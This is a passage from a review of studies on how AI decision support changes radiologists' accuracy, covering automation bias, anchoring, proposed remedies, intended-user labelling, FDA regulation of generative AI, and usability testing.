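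In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer. With AI, the radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They looked longer at the area of the tumour (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and looked at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%). The investigators call this a more efficient search, which is true when the software marks the right place, but searching less of the breast leaves less chance of finding a cancer somewhere else.

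Readers can also lose sensitivity across a whole study. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a list with far more cancers than a screening clinic would see. AI set up for ordinary screening lowered their sensitivity from 81% to 75% and raised their specificity from 67% to 86%. When the AI was wrong, some readers dropped a correct suspicion more readily than others, and the signs of cancer in the image also affected how readily they did so.

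### Accepting a false mark

A false AI mark can lead a reader to suspect disease in a normal structure. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, with and without AI marks. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and some of the false marks pointed to harmless variants that resemble one. On scans with false marks, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

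In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists would have sent more than 80% of healthy patients for a CT scan when given false "abnormal" labels, up from about half without them. Taib and colleagues found the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area on one of these mammograms without AI, and only two did with it.

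How each system presented its output may explain the difference. Bernstein's radiologists saw only the label "abnormal". Taib's readers saw marks with suspicion scores, and the study counted any mark scoring at least 10 out of 100 as positive. The marks on that one mammogram scored 10 and 35. A reader worried about an area might reasonably be reassured by a score of 10, so some of these "false positives" may have given readers useful information. Practice could also have contributed to the improvement, because the reading with AI always came second.

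### Anchoring on a suggested category

Anchoring means that a person's final judgement shifts towards a number or category they saw early. In breast imaging, the usual anchor is a BI-RADS category, a standard rating on which 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 mean suspicious.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

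| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists read every mammogram with an AI suggestion. The table compares 28 mammograms with 12 others, and the experiment did not measure how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without AI. The loss caused by wrong AI is therefore probably smaller than the 60 points in the first row, although people often cite the table's figures as that loss. It is unlikely to be zero, because inexperienced readers followed suggestions that were too high much more than experienced readers did on the same images.

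In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues used smaller errors and varied when readers saw them. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The team moved 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one step. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers who saw the altered category before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after recording an opinion, they wrongly revised that opinion in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

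Readers who change their answer after seeing AI output don't always do so out of blind trust. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed their ratings after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they cited a finding they had overlooked about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they could feel surer without having learned anything new from the image.

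Clinicians' tendency to follow wrong AI output may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, who gave clinicians advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. A colleague's wrong opinion can therefore mislead a radiologist too, so adding a second human reader does not remove the problem.

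### Errors in draft reports

A draft report combines these risks because it can both invent findings and omit them. Acosta and colleagues planted errors in half of their draft CT reports, then compared ordinary reporting with reporting from the flawed drafts and, separately, from the sound ones. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in errors, but radiologists produced only about 15 reports from flawed drafts. The study also counted all the important errors in each signed report without tracking whether the radiologist had removed each planted one. A report could therefore count as no worse than usual even if the radiologist had left a planted error in place and avoided a different one.

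Two of the three readers were faster on average with drafts, while the third averaged 1,015 seconds per report with them and 947 without. The third may have been checking more carefully, or a few difficult scans may have raised the average, since that reader's median time fell slightly.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review, raises the concern that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the AI's output deserves. The studies it found had not tested this directly. A good test would have the AI miss the same nodule in two ways, by leaving it unmarked on the image or by stating that the lungs are clear, and compare how many radiologists find it in each case.

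### Giving correct output too little weight

Readers can also lose accuracy by ignoring correct AI output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without the AI's estimated probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI did not help them on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of them.

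The economists compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated its output as independent evidence, even though they and the AI were often responding to the same features of the image.

An invented case shows how the two errors differ. A radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a high score, which is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. If that score were independent of what the radiologist had seen, the odds should rise to 6 to 4, a chance of 60%. A radiologist who gives the score too little weight might stop at 35%. But the AI might have scored the X-ray highly because of the same faint shadow the radiologist had already taken into account. Among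 patients with that shadow, the score might be only twice as common in those with pneumonia, and the right answer would be odds of 2 to 4, or 33%. A radiologist who went to 60% would be counting the shadow twice.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to have either the radiologist or the AI read a case alone than to have the radiologist read it with AI help. That conclusion assumes that a hospital may let software read some cases alone.

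Other studies also show that readers don't get the full benefit of AI. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), the AI alone outperformed residents and medical students who had its help on chest X-rays. The result may not hold for senior radiologists.

Radiologists are often right to doubt the software, however. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested fracture software on children with brittle bones. At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of those occasions. In most of the 76, the AI had missed a fracture. This is evidence that readers can resist AI errors, but it doesn't establish how often they do, because the count leaves out occasions when most of the radiologists followed a wrong output.

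Readers may be more sceptical of software than of each other. In many European screening programmes, two people read every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after an AI with second readers who read after a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms than a human first reader and the second readers did not catch enough of them.

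Few radiologists in one survey reported deferring to AI, but people who search less without noticing it can't report it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian) surveyed 65 radiologists who used software for detecting bleeding in the brain. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and four said they looked less closely after a negative result. The software gave many false alarms, so its users may really be wary. But Taib's readers had long experience and still missed more of the cancers that the AI didn't mark.

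### Human-AI teams and the better of the two alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

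A radiologist and an AI can together be more accurate than either alone only if the radiologist can tell which of the AI's answers to change. A radiologist who recognises the few situations in which a more accurate AI fails, such as X-rays taken after surgery, will improve on its results, while one who overrules it at random will make them worse.

On average, people using AI did clearly better than people alone, so the finding does not mean that AI makes radiologists less accurate. This comparison is also closer to the FDA's requirement for detection and diagnosis aids. The comparison with the better of people alone or AI alone matters most where the AI could work alone, which US clearances for these aids do not allow. The pooled experiments also included many tasks unlike radiology and many participants who were not experts, so the averages can't predict the effect of a particular device.

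The meta-analysis undermines the assumption that two checks are always safer than one. A manufacturer or professional body that expects a radiologist with AI to outperform both the radiologist and the AI working alone needs to show that this is true for the device in question.

### Remedies that investigators have tested

**Delaying the AI output.** Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises residents to form an opinion before opening the AI output and calls this the lowest-effort protection against anchoring. His own experiment gives this advice little support. Wrong AI output swayed readers in 33.9% of cases when they had already recorded an opinion and in 36.1% when they had not. The figures aren't fully comparable, because some readers who saw the AI output first might have chosen the wrong category anyway, but a large protective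 effect should still have been visible. Recording the first opinion also lets a hospital find out later how often the AI led readers to change a correct reading.

**Explanations.** In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps roughly halved the share of readings in which wrong advice swayed the radiologists, to 17.8% when they saw the AI first and 17.2% when they saw it second. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, because the heatmaps always came in the last session, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time. Bernstein and colleagues found that missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when a box marked the suspicious area. They suggest that boxes on some images leave readers with more attention for the others. This is plausible, but the box condition also came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement here too.

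Two larger experiments were less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and that adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) tested two types of explanation on 220 physicians, mostly radiologists, reading chest X-rays. A local explanation highlights the part of the image behind the AI's advice, and a global one shows similar images from earlier cases.

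| AI advice | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Highlighting helped physicians accept good advice but not reject bad advice. This kind of explanation also cannot cover a tumour the software has missed, because there is no mark to explain.

**Showing confidence or withholding doubtful output** According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, but his experiment did not test this. A displayed score can also mislead. Pesapane points out that a score of 87 does not necessarily mean an 87% chance of cancer. A related idea is selective prediction, in which the software gives no answer when its confidence is low. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, this reduced the harm from automation bias overall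 but increased false negatives. Readers may take a missing answer as a sign that the patient is healthy.

**Warnings and training.** *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias. The participants classified invented tissue samples for invented diseases, so the result shows that warnings can work, but not that they would work on a radiologist late in a long shift. None of the radiology experiments above compared trained with untrained readers. The nearest evidence is discouraging because Dratsch's readers had practised on 10 cases in which the system was always right, as in many product demonstrations.

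**Accountability.** Dratsch also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, but Bernstein's results suggest this could backfire. Radiologists accepted more false alarms when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file (86.0%) than when they believed the hospital would delete it (80.5%). Agreeing with the AI may feel safer if a lawyer could later read its output. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey, 21 of the 65 radiologists said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software.

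**Changing the threshold.** Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers coped better with false marks than with missing ones. But median reading time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds on mammograms with none to 34 seconds on those with four or more.

### How realistic the planted errors are

A common objection to these experiments is that no hospital would use software that is wrong so often. The AI was wrong in 30% of test cases in both Dratsch's and Pesapane's experiments, and on 28 of 60 mammograms (47%) in Taib's. The error rate in Bernstein's experiment, 12 in 90 (13%), is closer to that of a real product.

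These experiments can't estimate the total amount of harm. They measure how often readers follow the AI when it is wrong, and a hospital has to combine that with the software's real error rate. Suppose a group of 10,000 women has 50 cancers, and the software leaves five of them unmarked. If radiologists' sensitivity for those five fell by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's experiment, they would miss about 1.6 more cancers on average. The software would make up for this if it raised their sensitivity for the other 45 by about 3.6 points. A device can therefore cause a large drop in sensitivity when it is wrong and still help patients overall.

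How often readers follow wrong output may depend on how often the AI is wrong. If readers in an experiment notice that it is wrong in three cases out of 10, they should trust it less, and the experiment would then understate how often they would follow a more accurate product. In routine screening, nearly every mammogram without a mark is cancer-free, so radiologists have good reason to relax when they see no marks. Most marks are false, so radiologists learn to dismiss them. They may therefore be more likely than readers in an experiment to miss unmarked cancers, and less likely to accept false marks. But they also know that a mistake could hurt a patient, which may make them more careful.

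A high error rate may be realistic for draft reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers recorded missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and false findings in 11.3%, compared with 17.8% and 9.7% for radiologists' own reports. A radiologist who edits drafts of that quality would have to correct errors many times a day.

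## How the user's qualifications change the results and the safety claim

A reader study measures how a device and a group of readers perform together. Of the five quantities in the error model, only the share of cases in which the AI is wrong depends on the software alone. The other four describe how often readers would be right unaided and how often they switch to the AI's right and wrong answers. All four can change with a different group of readers, so a gain measured in radiologists may not hold for other users.

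At least among radiologists, a clinician's training predicts very little about how using AI will change their performance, so a manufacturer can't test one group and work out the result for another.

### Experience among radiologists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists who judged chest X-rays for 15 findings with and without AI. The study shares its data collection with Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, so the two are not independent evidence. The radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100, which the team compared with the reference standard. Without AI, they were off by about 6 to 14 points on average. Across all findings, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from 1.4 points closer to the standard to 1.3 points further away. When they judged whether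 the X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from 5.6 points closer to 8.9 points further away.

The team then tried to predict which radiologists would gain from AI, using how long 136 of them had practised, whether they specialised in the chest and whether they had used AI tools before. None of these factors predicted gains well, separately or together. The radiologists whom the combined model predicted would gain less improved by 0.09 points, and those it predicted would gain more improved by 0.07. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that gained 0.47 points from one that lost 0.36. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of experience.

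Like experience, skill did not reliably predict who benefited from AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add about 0.3 points of benefit. With separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Chance alone can produce such a pattern when the same cases are used for both. Suppose two radiologists both have a true average error of 10 points, but one has a bad day and the other a good day, so their unaided errors are 12 and 8. If both then have an error of 10 with an AI that does nothing, the first seems to have gained 2 points and the second to have lost 2. Any reader study that ranks its readers by their unaided scores and then reports that the weakest gained most may have mistaken this chance variation for a real difference.

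The AI's errors mattered more. The further its prediction was from the truth, the less the radiologists gained. This held for all the findings combined and for half of them individually.

This result can be true even though very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. Experienced readers may follow wrong output less often but also make fewer mistakes that correct output could fix, so their average gain could be about the same as a beginner's.

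### Physicians with less imaging training

That study included only radiologists, so it can't show what happens when the user is not one. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave the same eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less practice. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, right for six cases and wrong for two. People wrote all the suggestions, including those the team labelled as coming from an AI.

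| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right on both cases with wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Right on all eight cases | 13.0% | 3.9% |
| Right on four cases or fewer | 2.9% | 27.6% |

The first two rows imply that the radiologists were right in about 50% of readings with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 38%. So the radiologists were the better safeguard, but more than a quarter of them caught neither error. The gap in accuracy between readings with right and wrong advice was about the same in both groups (40% and 38%), so the radiologists may simply have known more and been no harder to mislead. The experiment can't show whether this is true because it had no readings without advice.

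The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but followed it as often as advice from a colleague. A user's stated scepticism is therefore poor evidence that they will catch errors. Nothing else the team measured about the participants predicted who would be misled in either group.

Newer studies of people outside radiology tend to be small. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* had five physicians read 82 X-rays with and without AI, but only two were emergency physicians, too few to represent the profession. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* did test doctors who would use the software at the bedside, three intensive care specialists and three residents. But the doctors did not all read the same X-rays, so a difference between specialists and residents could come partly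 from the images.

Pooling studies increases the sample size, but the results differ by task. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, another meta-analysis, compared the accuracy of junior and senior clinicians using AI. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive report when there is a fracture divided by the odds when there isn't. After adjustment for the type of scan, juniors' odds ratio was about an eleventh of seniors'. If seniors had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, juniors would have about 73% each. The estimate is very imprecise (the interval runs from about a half to a sixtieth), and seniority was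 not significant before the adjustment. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that AI brings juniors up to the level of seniors.

*Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* reports interviews with Médecins Sans Frontières staff who used tuberculosis software in Manila. Staff said the heatmaps helped people with only basic X-ray skills find abnormalities, and that they looked again more carefully when the software disagreed with them. The interviews did not measure whether the second look led to the right answer.

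### A radiologists' device in the emergency department

Less trained users can gain more from a device on average and still be worse at catching its errors. The older mammography software provides some weak evidence of this. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review, describes how Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the readings of 50 professionals who had each interpreted 180 mammograms with and without the software. With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of 45 fairly easy cancers, which is less than one extra cancer each. The six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of 15 difficult cancers, or about two fewer each. The team used the same data to divide the readers into groups, so chance may explain part of the difference.

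Suppose a manufacturer has tested fracture software on radiologists, and a hospital decides to show the output to its emergency physicians as well. This is a natural choice because emergency physicians often act on bone X-rays before a radiologist has reported them, according to *Diagnostic Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Software*. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* puts the rate of missed fractures in emergency departments at 2% to 9% and reports that errors are more common at night, when some hospitals can't reach a consultant radiologist.

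Suppose 200 patients have a fracture and the software marks 180 of them. All the figures are invented.

| | 180 fractures marked | 20 fractures not marked | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 160 | 14 | 174 |
| Radiologists with the software | 172 | 12 | 184 |
| Emergency physicians alone | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Emergency physicians with the software | 168 | 4 | 172 |

With the software, the emergency physicians find 22 more fractures and the radiologists find 10 more, so the device looks better in the emergency department by the FDA's test of improvement. But the emergency physicians find only 4 of the 20 fractures that the software misses, while the radiologists find 12. Even with the software, the emergency physicians find slightly fewer fractures than the radiologists do without it, and fewer than the software does on its own.

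The software's effect on patient safety depends on whether a radiologist still reports every X-ray in the morning. If one does, the software has prevented 22 overnight misses. If the hospital stops those reports because it has the software, the number of fractures found falls from 184 to 172.

The manufacturer knows none of the emergency physicians' figures, because it tested only radiologists. Its claims fare as follows:

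| Claim from the radiologist study | Does it hold for emergency physicians? |
|---|---|
| The software marks 90% of fractures | Yes, if the patients and X-ray machines are similar |
| Users find 5 percentage points more fractures | No; the gain could be larger, smaller or negative |
| Users raise no more false alarms | No; they may accept false marks that a radiologist would dismiss |
| Users catch most fractures that the software misses | No; this depends most on the user's own skill |
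| Reading takes less time | No; the two groups work differently |
| Radiologists improve with the software | Yes, but only for X-rays that a radiologist reads with it |

A standalone comparison can't show how a physician would perform with the software. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared chest X-ray software with one emergency physician, using CT as the reference standard. The software contributed most on collapsed lungs, nodules and rib fractures, while the physician more often caught fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse that the software had missed. In principle, each could catch what the other missed. The investigators simulated this by counting a finding as present if either reported it, or only if both did, and found the usual trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A real physician follows neither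 rule, and the investigators call for a crossover study with several readers to find out how physicians use the software's results.

### How labels describe users

The hospital in the example may not have broken any instruction. The American College of Radiology complained in its April 2025 letter that public documents often list a device's intended user as a "healthcare professional", or even the "healthcare system", when the output seems to need a specialist. Vendors may then sell the device, and hospitals use it, in ways the FDA's reviewers did not foresee.

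The vagueness is understandable because the FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers to describe everyone who interacts with a device, which can include technicians, patients, caregivers and the administrators who decide how to deploy it. The same list therefore covers both the person who installs the software and the person who uses it to diagnose cancer. According to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), some of the ambiguity also seems to come from products that a vendor installs across a whole hospital group.

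The college's remedy is to separate out the people who are medically responsible for interpreting the output. It wants the model card, a short public summary of what an AI product does and how well, to state the qualifications that the manufacturer recommends for them, such as a medical specialty, and to leave out every broader or secondary role. It also wants those qualifications in the 510(k) summary and in the part of the labelling that explains the output. (The draft guidance mentions users' expected characteristics only where it discusses the input.)

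Such a label would help a hospital see that a study of radiologists doesn't show how its emergency department staff would perform with the device. But a label can't stop anyone from using the device. The petition's qualified-user condition would have gone further by limiting where manufacturers could distribute an exempt product.

In comments of January 2025, the American College of Radiology argued that reader improvement studies have been less useful because the intended users are so varied and ill-defined. The college also uses this to support its case for standalone tests, which is less convincing. Studies of vaguely defined users are hard to interpret because nobody knows whom the readers represent. Once the label says "certified radiologists", the manufacturer knows whom to recruit, and the results are easier to interpret.

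### What would show that a user is qualified

The college suggests defining users by specialty, board certification, or training and experience. These qualifications are easy to check and, on average, identify better readers, as Gaube's comparison shows. But individual readers vary within each group, so a hospital that relied on certification alone would also approve the radiologists who followed wrong advice both times.

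Training on the device could teach users where it fails. The petition relied partly on such training, and the college asked the FDA to say what an adequate programme contains, how anyone would verify that it works, and who is responsible for running it. Nobody has answered these questions. Training is also not always enough, since Yu's radiologists were introduced to the software and saw examples of its predictions before they started, and its errors still made them less accurate. Gaube and colleagues suggest a library of test cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. That seems more useful than a general demonstration, although their experiment did not test it.

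A third possibility is to measure how accurately each person reads without the device. This is closest to the college's definition of a qualified user, someone who could provide the same service without the software. But a short test gives only a rough estimate. A reader who gets 40 of 50 cases right scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A good score also doesn't show what the reader will do when the software disagrees.

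To measure that directly, the hospital would need to show the reader wrong output. If someone who was right on 20 cases unaided gives up 6 of those answers when the software contradicts them, the estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. A precise estimate for each reader would take more cases than most hospitals could spare. A manufacturer could instead test a sample of the intended users once, in a reader study, for every hospital that buys the product. A credential would then be enough to show that a particular doctor belongs to the group in the study.

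### Software that reports without a reader

In the most extreme case, a device has no qualified user. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which permits sale in the European Union, for software called ChestLink that reports some chest X-rays on its own. It issues a final report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and sends all others to a radiologist.

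In the error model, the user of such a report always follows the output, so every AI error becomes an error in the report and every human error that the AI would have avoided disappears. Whether patients gain depends only on whether the software makes fewer or less serious errors than a radiologist would have made on the same X-rays. A standalone test can measure the software's side of that comparison directly, so standalone testing is best suited to this use, which has the least human protection.

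The test has to be large because the errors should be rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 normal reports misses a dangerous finding, the company would need about 3,000 normal reports from the software with no such miss. Suppose 10,000 patients have chest X-rays and 4,000 of the images are abnormal. The software reports 1,820 as normal, but 20 of these are abnormal. If radiologists would also have overlooked 12 of the 20, automatic reporting causes 8 additional misses. If they would have raised false alarms on 3% of the 1,800 truly normal X-rays, it also prevents 54 false alarms. Whether the additional misses matter more than the prevented false alarms depends on what the 8 patients had.

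The software may still affect how radiologists read the X-rays it leaves them. Once it has removed the easiest normal ones, the share of abnormal X-rays in their pile rises from 40% to about 49%. Radiologists may become more suspicious of every image, or tire sooner because the easy ones have gone. A company would need a reader study or a trial to find out whether either happens.

The American College of Radiology told the FDA in 2025 that the agency's draft guidance left out autonomous AI and devices whose users can't act as a safeguard. SimonMed (2026), a large US chain of outpatient imaging centres, says it is already exploring automatic chest X-ray reports written by a model adapted to its own patients. The adaptation raised the model's sensitivity for lung nodules from 62.6% to 80.8%. At that setting, the model would still miss about one nodule in five. A radiologist editing a draft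 report might catch the missed nodules, but nobody would if the report went out unreviewed.

### Who reviews the output of generative AI

Generative AI makes the user's role harder to define, because the same draft report can go to a radiologist for editing or straight to the patient. In January 2025, the American College of Radiology proposed three risk tiers based largely on who reviews the output.

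| Tier | Generative AI output | Example for a chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Help with workflow that raises little concern about safety or effectiveness | Finding the patient's earlier reports |
| Medium | Drafts that a qualified person must review before they affect care | A draft report for a radiologist to correct and approve |
| Highest | Output that affects care with minimal, nominal or no qualified review | The same report sent directly to the patient and the referring doctor |

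The risk tiers rightly depend on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. A doctor who ordered the X-ray also counts as an unqualified reviewer, since most referring doctors couldn't tell that a fluent report had left out a tumour.

The word "nominal" makes the tiers hard to apply. When a radiologist studies the image and rewrites the draft, the use belongs in the medium tier. If the same radiologist is behind schedule and signs most drafts after a glance, it belongs in the highest tier, though the product and its label haven't changed. A manufacturer can't promise which will happen. The college proposed tracking the differences between drafts and signed reports. Fewer differences could mean better drafts or less checking, so a hospital would also need a second radiologist to read a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts.

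The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 starts instead from how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: the software gives information, recommends an action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. The FDA paper's second axis is the consequences of a wrong output. Lenz notes that the two axes correspond to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971.

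A draft X-ray report is hard to place on the first axis because an ordinary report contains both information ("There is a 6 mm nodule") and recommendations ("repeat the CT in six months"). The FDA asks whether an output's wording and specificity should affect its risk, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes an output less of a recommendation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers, replied that adding this disclaimer does not. It also said the agency should publish objective criteria with worked examples, since two companies could otherwise classify similar products differently.

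According to Mondaq's account of the paper, human review has limits because generative AI sounds authoritative, so users may trust it too much.

The Chamber says the consequences axis should take account of "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" between the output and the clinical decision. It objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it, and would instead look at what happens before anyone acts on the output. It makes sense to consider the reviewer, but not on this axis, because a missed cancer is equally serious whoever reviewed the report. A reviewer can only make the error less likely to get through, and how much less likely has to be measured. If a manufacturer could lower the severity rating by naming a radiologist in the label, it would get credit for a safeguard that nobody had tested.

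Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment among the tests that the FDA is considering. In shadow deployment, the software runs on real patients but clinicians don't act on its output. This can show how often a draft report is wrong in a particular hospital, but not whether radiologists correct the errors. The Chamber asked for examples of when shadow testing could show how well a product fits clinical workflow. It can do so only in a limited sense, because nobody uses the output in their work.

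The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, much as the college has proposed for reader studies. Lenz notes that the agency's written policy already allows this kind of trade, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the college wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

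The agency has time to decide before many such products are in use. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. The discussion paper has since drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said that the goal is formal guidance.

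## Usability testing and how it fits with reader studies

A reader study measures whether clinicians' answers improve with a device, but it seldom shows why an answer was wrong. The radiologist may have trusted the software too much, misunderstood a setting or failed to notice that the software had not run. Manufacturers use usability testing, also called human factors testing, to find such causes. Investigators watch people use the device and look for design features that lead to dangerous mistakes.

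Many of the FDA's examples involve equipment that people handle, such as infusion pumps and blood glucose meters. Radiologists handle almost nothing when they use software that circles lung nodules, and their dangerous mistakes are mostly errors of judgement. Usability tests and reader studies can both miss the most important of these errors, relying on the software when it is wrong.

### The FDA's method, step by step

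The main US guide is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). FDA revised it on 3 August 2026, but according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision mainly updated the terms to match current standards and left the core expectations unchanged.

The manufacturer starts by describing the users, their workplaces and the interface. Users include the people who install and maintain the device. The interface includes everything the user sees, hears or touches, as well as the labelling and training. For the nodule software, the team would record that radiologists read in dim rooms, often with interruptions, and that they range from new consultants to people with 30 years of practice.

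The team then breaks the use of the device into tasks. The FDA's example is a glucose meter, whose user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do. With the nodule software, nearly all the tasks are like those last three. For each task, the team works out what errors people could make, what might cause them, what harm could follow and how to prevent it.

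A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. The FDA counts compromised medical care as harm, so overlooking a lung cancer qualifies. The agency tells manufacturers to choose critical tasks by the severity of the harm, not its probability, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate and designers discover many errors only when they first watch someone use the product.

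The team tests prototypes in formative evaluations to find those surprises early. Participants may think aloud as they work, and the company's own employees can take part, although they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it. The team then changes the design to remove the hazards it found. The FDA and ISO 14971 both rank such changes above warnings and training, since a manual may not be at hand and people forget what they learned.

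One of the FDA's examples of safer design is automating a function that people often get wrong by hand. That works well for a calculation that a machine always gets right. Software that finds nodules also automates something people get wrong, but it makes its own mistakes, and users may stop checking for them.

The last step is human factors validation. The participants must resemble the real users, work with the final interface in realistic conditions and perform every critical task. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group, or at least 30 for software used by both radiologists and emergency physicians.

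The FDA sets no pass rate for usability testing. Investigators record every error and near miss, then interview the participants to find the cause. Suppose one radiologist in 15 thinks an X-ray shows no nodules when the software has not yet analysed it, because the words "analysis pending" are small and grey. Even with a 93% success rate, the manufacturer should change the message and test it again, because the error could cause serious harm and a clearer message would prevent it.

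### What 15 people can reveal

If a share p of users would make a certain error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^15.

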